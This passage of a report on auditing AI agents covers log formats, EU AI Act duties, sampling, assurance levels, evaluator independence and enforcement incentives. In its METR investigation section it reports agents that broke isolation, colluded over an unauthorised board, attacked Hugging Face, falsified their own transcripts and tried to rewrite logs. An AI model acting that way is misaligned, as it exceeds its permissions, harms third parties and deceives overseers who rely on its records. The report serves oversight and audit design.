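The method works only if someone added the patterns when the agents wrote the text, so it cannot help a company that did not prepare. Because it applies only to text, it might help establish which agent wrote a misleading email to a supplier, but not which agent sent a bank transfer or whether anyone approved the transfer. Nian and colleagues present it as a partial remedy, not a substitute for logs.

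### Two proposals for a common format

If every vendor designs its own log, an auditor has to learn a new format for each agent and may be unable to connect the logs. Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, address different parts of this problem.

Sharif's draft specifies the contents of each entry, including the time, the agent, the software version, the type of action and the result. Each entry must also state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, because an entry written after a payment cannot prove that a check took place before it. Under the draft, a high-risk system that makes a payment should produce one entry for the decision to allow it and another for the outcome.

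*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on connecting records from different organisations. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log might look correct on its own, so an auditor has to follow the request through all three to find the mistake. The draft therefore has the user's system, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, with shared identifiers that link the records.

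| | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The content of each entry | The links between organisations' records |
| Who records | The agent or, preferably, a separate component | Each participant, for its own part |
| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Optional evidence of a record's origin and optional outside logging |
| Intended status | Standard | Information only |
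| Expiry date | 19 February 2027 | 11 March 2027 |

The drafts are largely compatible, since entries in Sharif's format could serve as the agent's part of the wider record. Both are individual proposals that their authors can revise or replace at any time, so a vendor that follows either one cannot claim to meet an IETF standard.

Sharif's format also omits fields that an auditor may need. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores a hash of the details sent to a tool. For a payment, those details include the amount and account number, so an auditor with only the log could not tell whether the payment was above $10,000. The company would have to keep the original details in a separate system, which the draft permits. The auditor could then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them.

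### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Their logs must include the period of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

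Two other articles cover how long logs must be kept. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. When an agent runs on a vendor's platform, the logs may never be under the deployer's control, so the deployer should secure access to them in its contract.

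These duties do not apply yet. Article 12 and *Article 26* of the AI Act take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. Sharif's draft gives the earlier date of August 2026 and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, so a company should not use it as a guide to the law.

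The invoice agent would probably fall outside these articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if the agents assess creditworthiness. It also reports that the European standard on logging was still a working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year.

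A company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to tell from its logs whether its own rules were followed. The article does not list the facts an auditor would need to check a payment, or mention hash chains or signatures. Keeping logs for six months is also of little use if nobody can find them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The invoice company can test its own retrieval by asking an employee to produce the full record of one payment from five months ago.

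### Privacy, secrecy and storage

A detailed log can help thieves as well as auditors, because it may contain passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling these in 1,326 raw records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and included them in commands. The researchers' own log contained no such text, because their software left out the content of messages and files before storing anything. This meant an auditor could see that an agent had edited a file, but not what it had written.

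Someone can work out a hashed value by guessing if it has few possible values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, so someone can use a computer to hash them all in minutes and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the number before hashing it and keeping that value secret.

Data protection law can require a company to erase someone's personal data, but removing an entry breaks a hash chain. Sharif would replace the entry with a tombstone, a record that keeps the original hash and gives the reason for the deletion, so that the checking software accepts the gap. But an employee could use a tombstone to remove evidence of a breach, so the company should require a second person to approve each one and keep a record of the request that led to it.

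The invoice company would do better to keep two stores. The protected log would contain the facts its rules require and a hash of each supporting document. Invoices, emails and reasoning would go in a separate encrypted store with tighter access. The company could then delete an email without breaking the chain, as long as the log contained no personal data from it. Outside auditors could check most payments without seeing confidential prices, and request individual documents when needed.

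Nian and colleagues suggest similar measures, including selective recording and encryption, but acknowledge that their paper does not establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. The company can test this for its own rules by giving an auditor a sample log and counting the rules that the auditor cannot judge as followed or broken.

Storage is a minor expense for an agent like this. Sharif recommends limiting each entry to 64 KB. At two entries per payment, 250,000 payments a year would need at most 32 GB, which fits on an inexpensive memory stick. Full documents take up more space, and staff need time to manage access and deletion requests. The company could keep the payment log for as long as its other accounting records, since a supplier may bring a claim years later. It could delete the emails and reasoning much sooner unless a dispute is open.

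## Carrying out the audit

By the end of its first year, the invoice agent has made 250,000 payments, and the company has kept a record of each one. Its insurer now wants an outside auditor to establish whether the agent followed the three payment rules. The auditor's work has eight steps:

1. Fix the question and the rules.
2. Secure access to the evidence, on terms that protect the auditor's independence.
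3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Select the records to examine.
5. Reconstruct what happened.
6. Reach a verdict.
7. Publish the findings.
8. Check the repairs.

### Fixing the question and the rules

An audit can answer a specific question such as "Did the agent pay any changed account last year without a call-back check?" if the records contain the necessary facts, but "Is the agent safe?" is too vague.

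The auditor should decide what question to test before looking at any results, because someone who chooses a test afterwards can easily choose one the agent passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits for the companies that build the most capable AI models, suggests that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance.

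The auditor also needs the version of each rule that applied on each date. If the company had raised its approval threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 in June, an unapproved payment of $7,000 would have broken the rule in May but not in July.

The contract should list the systems and questions it leaves out, with reasons, and should let the auditor follow a lead beyond the original scope. For example, if the agent's log contains signs that an employee sometimes pays suppliers directly through the bank, an auditor restricted to that log could not find out whether those payments were proper. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let an organisation meet its commitments in form but not in substance.

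### What each kind of access can establish

| The auditor can examine | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the developer claims | Whether the claims are true |
| The agent's outputs in tests | How often it breaks rules in those tests | How it behaves in real work |
| Logs | Whether recorded actions followed the rules | Why a breach happened; anything nobody logged |
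| Models, staff and training records as well | Likely causes, and whether a breach could recur | Careful concealment |

Many buyers have access only to public documents about an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues reviewed such documents for the AI Agent Index. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used, general-purpose products that were publicly available by the end of 2025. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other person checked every entry. The team then gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes, and 23% of the developers replied in some form.

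The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the safety fields, 135 of 240 (56%) were empty. Only four products had public safety evaluations of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, since it may not cover the tools the agent uses.

An auditor who can run the agent could send it thousands of test invoices and count the breaches. The breach rate in real use may differ, because real suppliers send messier invoices and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much about other settings from test results.

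Logs are better evidence of what the agent did in real work, but they may not explain why. An auditor with access to the model could rerun a misdirected payment, changing one detail of the invoice at a time to find out which one caused the mistake. Training records might show that the developer rewarded the agent for finishing payments quickly. Employees can tell the auditor things that no system recorded, for example that clerks usually tick the call-back box before they make the call.

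An auditor who reads confidential documents can find weak arguments but still depends on the company for many of the facts. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Preserving the evidence

As soon as the company expects an audit, it should suspend automatic deletion and give the auditor a copy of the logs, with hashes that would reveal later changes. It should also keep the agent's instructions, its settings and, if possible, the exact model. If the developer has retired the model, the auditor cannot reproduce a failure.

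The auditor then becomes responsible for protecting the copy. METR reported two security incidents at its own organisation in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes that nobody accessed sensitive information.

### Choosing which payments to check

If the log contains every fact needed to apply a rule, software can check all 250,000 payments against that rule. The auditor needs a sample to check facts that must be confirmed manually, such as whether a supplier received the call that a clerk recorded.

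The number of random records needed for a chosen chance of seeing at least one breach is:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here c is the chance the auditor wants of including at least one breach in the sample, p is the breach rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If one payment in 1,000 is a breach, a 95% chance requires a sample size, n, of 2,995 payments, or about 3,000.

| Breach rate | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing a breach |
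|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Reviewing 3,000 records at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If the auditor finds no breaches in them, the true breach rate is probably below one in 1,000, but there could still have been nearly 250 breaches over the year.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. An auditor who recognises only 80% of them has a 91% chance of finding at least one. The sample also has to cover the whole year. An auditor who checked only the 3,000 payments from three days in March could not detect a fault that began in June.

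#### Why changed bank details need a separate sample

A random sample is a poor way to find breaches of the call-back rule. Only 5,000 of the year's payments went to recently changed accounts, so a random sample of 3,000 payments would include about 60 of them.

Suppose employees skipped the call for one in 100 of the 5,000 payments to changed accounts. There would then be 50 breaches among all 250,000 payments, and the random sample would have a 45% chance of including at least one. If the auditor instead drew 300 records from only the payments to changed accounts, the chance would be about 95%, with a tenth of the work.

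If one payment in the year went to a thief, this sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of including it, compared with 1.2% for the random sample of 3,000. Diverted payments account for most of the company's expected loss, so there is a good case for checking every changed account.

If each changed account received ten payments while it counted as recent, the 5,000 payments involve only 500 changes. The auditor could confirm all 500 with the suppliers in about 42 hours, at five minutes each.

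The auditor should still take a random sample of the other payments, since the company may be wrong about where the risk lies. The report should give the results for the two groups separately. If 3 of 300 payments to changed accounts broke a rule and none of 1,000 other payments did, an overall rate of 3 in 1,300 would hide the violation rate of about 1% among the riskiest payments.

### Reconstructing a payment and reaching a verdict

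For each payment in the sample, the auditor puts the records in order, from the invoice's arrival to the bank's confirmation, and compares them with evidence from outside the company. The auditor should decide separately whether the rule was broken and who was responsible. Suppose the agent held a payment and asked for a call-back, and a clerk recorded a call that never took place. The company broke its rule, but the clerk was at fault, or perhaps the manager who assigned the clerk 200 calls that day.

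If the records cannot settle whether a payment complied, the auditor should report the question as undecided and explain which fact is missing. But when a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, a company could improve its results by withholding the worst records.

The company should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose documenting the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what changed and why.

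### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how such an audit works in practice, and describes both their findings and the problems with their evidence.

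#### Scope and access

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of the security test had contributed to what happened.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded unauthorised communication between agents during training, which began in May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

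The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, by their estimate. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

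#### How the choice of records changed the findings

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what each agent did and reasoned, that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. During the second visit, the investigators suspected that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI later estimated that they covered about 30%.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main unauthorised message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. A company that selects evidence according to what it thinks happened can leave out whatever it hasn't yet discovered, even if it is trying to help.

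To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to a specific action, six only to an agent, and one to neither. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, though gaps in transcripts reduced coverage of that activity to a little over 90%.

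If a sample of 100 messages contains one miss, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. Sampling messages also cannot reveal agents that took part without posting any.

#### Doubts about the evidence

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records of some actions. The known cases were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Many agents also aimed to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The investigators found no successful attempt, but could not rule one out. These findings are a practical reason to keep an agent's log where the agent cannot access it.

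The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis and produced well over 1,000 pages. According to The Indian Express, Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, but a later search for tampering found them.

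GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that no one could have done an investigation of this kind in six days without AI.

An auditor in this position could have another developer's model repeat the analysis and have people read a random sample of whole transcripts. The human reading matters more because two models can miss the same problems.

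#### What the investigation could and could not establish

The strongest findings are about what happened. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test was scored. The message board supports the finding that agents cooperated, so this finding does not depend on any single transcript.

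The investigation did not establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not check OpenAI's own report. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the compromise of OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

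METR had proposed a wider kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned changes would address them. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to give the public basic facts, but not to tell OpenAI's customers whether the problem was fixed.

### Publishing the findings and checking the repairs

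Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommended fixes. The company's board would receive the full report. The public could get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. A statement about redactions, like the one from Wijk and colleagues, is also useful because readers cannot judge whether a deleted passage mattered.

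Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit the same day. But the contract should set a deadline, or the company could postpone publication by never finishing the repair.

The auditor should then test the fix. Suppose the invoice company responds to the audit by taking call-back records directly from its telephone system. The auditor could check the next 300 payments to changed accounts, which would come in over 15 working days. If all 300 had a genuine call, the rate of skipped calls would probably be below 1%.

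The auditor can also try to defeat the new control. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that a written description of the system would probably not have revealed.

### Levels of assurance for audits of AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, since a three-week audit and a three-year audit can both end with "we found no serious problems".

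| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to the model and some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, company records and staff | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
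| 3. High | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

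They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if major investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence in a Level 3 audit that a company's safeguards are poor.

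The METR investigation only partly fits this scale. Unredacted transcripts and staff interviews are typical of Level 2, but six days is shorter than a typical Level 1 audit. The scale also focuses mainly on whether the company is deceiving the auditor, while Wijk and colleagues had to consider whether the agents had falsified the evidence and whether the model reading it was reliable.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for whole companies, because testing one model in isolation can miss stolen data, undisclosed systems or poor decisions by managers. An invoice company would not normally commission such an audit, but it could ask its agent's developer which level the developer's last audit reached, then hire its own auditor to check the payments.

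### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started programmes, but on different terms.

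According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

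Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

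- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

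The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

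NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers criticism of these limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right based on the published terms.

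Employees also have to feel able to speak to auditors. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees before it announced the agreements. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Employees who fear dismissal are likely to tell an auditor less. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. An audit contract could also specify what employees may discuss without permission.

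### When the audited company chooses and pays

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's payment never depend on the audit's result. They do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still want to please the client for fear of losing future work or access. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture illustrates the conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. The relationship gives readers less reason to trust a favourable finding from Accenture,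 though it does not prove that the findings will be biased.

Unpaid evaluators are not completely independent either. METR took no money for the Hugging Face investigation, but, as The Indian Express points out, METR wrote in a footnote to its report that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies. A developer could punish an unwelcome report by refusing access next time.

Other industries limit the share of annual fees an auditor can earn from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor with equally sized clients needs at least seven to stay below 15%. That is difficult when only a few companies build the most advanced models, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

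Brundage and colleagues suggest that money for audits could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, instead of from the company being audited. An insurer has a reason to care about the failures it must pay for, but may care little about harms its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these options, since there is little evidence about how well they work.

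Even if someone else paid for the audit, a company could still set a narrow scope. Standard contract terms would help by guaranteeing a minimum level of access and stopping companies from shopping for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies, that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

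### Certificates that outlive a model update

Suppose an audit takes three months and the developer updates its model every month. By the time the auditor issues a certificate, the developer may be using a version the auditor never tested. A customer who sees the certificate a year later has even less reason to rely on it.

Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. They would check what changes faster more often, with a full review of management perhaps once a year, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous monitoring of the system's behaviour.

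The developer might not announce every update. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool called stampr-AI, which looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the interface customers use. It could alert an auditor to a change, but someone would still have to find out whether it mattered.

There is no agreed definition of a material change for AI. If every small correction suspended the certificate, the company would either stop improving the agent or ignore the suspensions. For the invoice agent, a new model or payment tool should clearly trigger a review, but a spelling correction on the approval screen should not.

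The company can reduce the need for new audits by separating the safeguards that depend on the model from those that don't. If the payment software blocks every transfer to an unconfirmed account, the part of the certificate covering that block can stay valid after a model update, provided the software and the agent's access to the bank stay the same. But if the company relies on the model to notice suspicious emails, it has to test that ability again with each new version.

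## Making developers and deployers answer for violations

Suppose the invoice company's auditor finds that employees skipped the call-back check for 50 payments to changed accounts last year. The company can fix the procedure within days without anyone's permission. A supplier seeking compensation or a regulator seeking to impose a fine needs more evidence, more time and a legal basis.

### Six responses, from repair to fines

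| Response | Who can impose it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The deployer, or the developer if the fault is in the model or agent | A confirmed breach and its likely cause |
| Reduced permissions | The deployer, or the platform that runs the agent | A trace of access the agent misused or never needed |
| Suspension | The deployer, or a developer or platform that cuts off access | Reasonable suspicion that a breach is continuing |
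| Contract remedies | The other party to the contract, with a court or arbitrator if they disagree | The contract term, the breach and usually the loss |
| Regulatory order | A regulator with power over that company and subject | A breach of a legal duty or, under some laws, a serious risk |
| Fine | A regulator or court | Proof of a breach that would survive an appeal |

The evidence required should increase with the harm that a mistaken response would do. An employee can stop the agent on suspicion alone because a mistaken stop does little damage. A fine should require stronger evidence, since a mistaken one can take years of appeals to reverse.

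The order of severity is approximate, because a suspension could cost the company more than a small fine. If the agent saves $600,000 a year in staff time, suspending it for 60 working days costs $144,000. The responses also serve different purposes, since a repair fixes the call-back procedure and a fine can take away the money the company saved by skipping calls.

The company controls the first three responses, so they work best when the breach costs it money. If the breach is profitable, someone outside the company has to act.

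### What a contract can add

A contract can set consequences for conduct that no law forbids. The invoice company could require the agent's developer to announce updates in advance, hand over traces within a week of a dispute and repair faults by a deadline. If the developer didn't comply, the company could withhold fees or end the contract.

Contract terms have to be specific enough that a breach can be proved. If a contract bars the developer from adding a payment tool without written consent, the agent's settings will show whether it added one. A requirement for "reasonable security" is harder to enforce, because the two companies can argue for months about what it means.

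A contract for an AI agent should have a separate clause on new tools. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns that a supplier with a general right to update its service may be able to alter its customer's legal position through those updates. For example, a retailer might let an agent check the status of orders but want to assess a feature that requests refunds separately. The article recommends that the contract define what the agent does at first and how the customer approves changes.

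Damages may be worth little if the contract limits the developer's liability. Suppose the developer charges $100,000 a year and the limit is one year's fees. If a faulty update led to the $5 million diversion, the company could recover at most 2% of its loss. The company's right to suspend the service might be worth more.

If the invoice company ran the agent on its own servers, it would gain better access to logs but lose a supplier it could hold responsible. *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* (Das, 2026) describes guidance from an Indian industry body on how existing law applies when several firms supply an agent. According to the guide, a business that controls the whole system would probably become the main legal owner of the agent's behaviour.

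The suppliers are outside this contract, so they usually have to rely on their own contracts with the company, civil liability or a regulator.

### How likely a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

Chance of a fine × size of the fine > saving from the breach

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that screen job applicants as high-risk and requires human oversight of them once its duties for such systems apply. If, for example, a company using an agent for this screening could then save €600,000 by skipping the oversight and would be fined €15 million if caught, breaking the rule would be profitable on average whenever the chance of a fine was below 4%.

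The chance of a fine depends on whether someone finds the breach and whether the regulator can prove it. If a regulator finds 20% of breaches and can prove 20% of those, the chance of a fine is 4%. If missing records mean it can prove only 10% of the breaches it finds, the chance falls to 2%, and the expected fine is €300,000, half of what the company saves. Better records can therefore strengthen deterrence without a change in the law on fines.

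A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what companies expect to pay. If regulators usually impose €3 million for this kind of breach, they would have to fine 20% of offenders to have the same effect. Companies that worry about their reputation may need less deterrence than the formula implies, while a company close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay.

The maximum fine also depends on the size of the company. For breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A small company with €20 million in sales could therefore be fined at most €600,000. If it saved €600,000 by breaking the rule, the maximum fine would only cancel the gain, even if the company were certain to be caught. The lower cap protects small firms from ruinous penalties, but regulators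 then need other responses, such as an order to stop using the agent.

Fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. If the company that screens applicants discovers a breach and reports it, it might pay the full €15 million. If it says nothing and has a 4% chance of being caught, its expected fine is €600,000. A regulator that relies on reports can penalise concealment separately or reduce the fine for prompt reporting. In this example, the reduced fine would have to be below €600,000 for reporting to cost the company less than concealment.

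### Why higher fines can lead to fewer audits

How often a regulator audits depends on how many breaches it expects to find, so the chance of a fine can change, although this section has treated it as fixed so far. Economists study this as an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training two AI models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers.

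The same reasoning applies to a regulator and a group of deployers. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach saves a deployer €600,000 and the fine is €15 million. An audit costs the regulator €20,000 and always finds any breach, and catching one prevents harm that the regulator values at €200,000.

If every deployer complied, the regulator would be wasting money on audits, so it would stop. Deployers would then start breaking the rule, which would make audits worthwhile again. The two sides balance only when some deployers break the rule and the regulator audits some of them:

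Audit rate = saving from a breach / fine

Breach rate = cost of an audit / value of catching a breach

These formulas leave out the cost of wrongly accusing a compliant company, which Agarwal and colleagues include in theirs. With the figures above, the regulator audits 4% of deployers and 10% of deployers break the rule.

| Change | Audit rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 10% |
| The fine doubles to €30 million | 2% | 10% |
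| The cost of an audit halves to €10,000 | 4% | 5% |
| The value of catching a breach doubles to €400,000 | 4% | 5% |

Doubling the fine halves the number of audits and leaves compliance unchanged. At first, the higher fine persuades more deployers to comply, but the regulator then finds fewer breaches and cuts its audits until breaking the rule is as attractive as before. Cheaper audits reduce breaches because the regulator is willing to keep auditing even when few deployers break the rule.

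The result depends on the regulator gaining nothing from a larger fine. If the regulator kept the money, a larger fine would make each audit more valuable to it, and breaches would fall. But it would also have a financial reason to find companies guilty. Real regulators may also audit because the law requires it, whatever they expect to find.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the balance is generally unstable, so they keep adjusting the rewards as the two models learn. In their experiments with a small language model, this reduced false answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. These experiments were about training models, so they don't show how companies respond to regulators.

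### Committing to audits in advance

A regulator can avoid this problem if it announces an audit rate and keeps to it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who might misreport their circumstances, for example to claim a benefit limited to people with savings below $2,000. An agency first commits to a chance of auditing each type of claim, and people then decide whether to tell the truth. Das and colleagues prove that in this setting, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the agency or society worse off.

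With 1,000 deployers, the difference is large:

| | Audits | Cost of audits | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 40 | €800,000 | 100 |
| Commitment to audit 4.1% | 41 | €820,000 | 0 |

In the model, one more audit prevents 100 breaches because deployers know that the regulator will not audit less once they comply. If the fine doubled, the regulator could commit to about half as many audits and still deter everyone.

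The audit rate has to be slightly above 4%, because at exactly 4% a deployer does equally well either way. Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent choose whatever is worst for the agency. They show that there may then be no best audit rate, since the agency could always save a little more by moving closer to the threshold.

Keeping the promise to audit is the hard part, because after a year in which 41 audits find nothing, a finance ministry may see the €820,000 spent on them as waste and cut the budget. A law can prevent this by fixing a minimum number of audits, and the regulator can select companies at random and publish how many it audited. If audits detect only half of the breaches at the companies audited, the audit rate has to double to 8.2%.

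Regulators may be able to run more checks by using AI themselves. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is building AI tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028. Another agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. These tools could make detection much cheaper, but they will produce false alarms, so somebody has to investigate each alert before imposing a penalty.

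### Laws, proposals and promises in December 2026

A company reading about new AI rules needs to know which ones it can already be penalised for breaking.

| Rule | Status | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Orders, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, with duties starting on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Orders and fines, with a lower maximum for small companies |
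| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | None yet |
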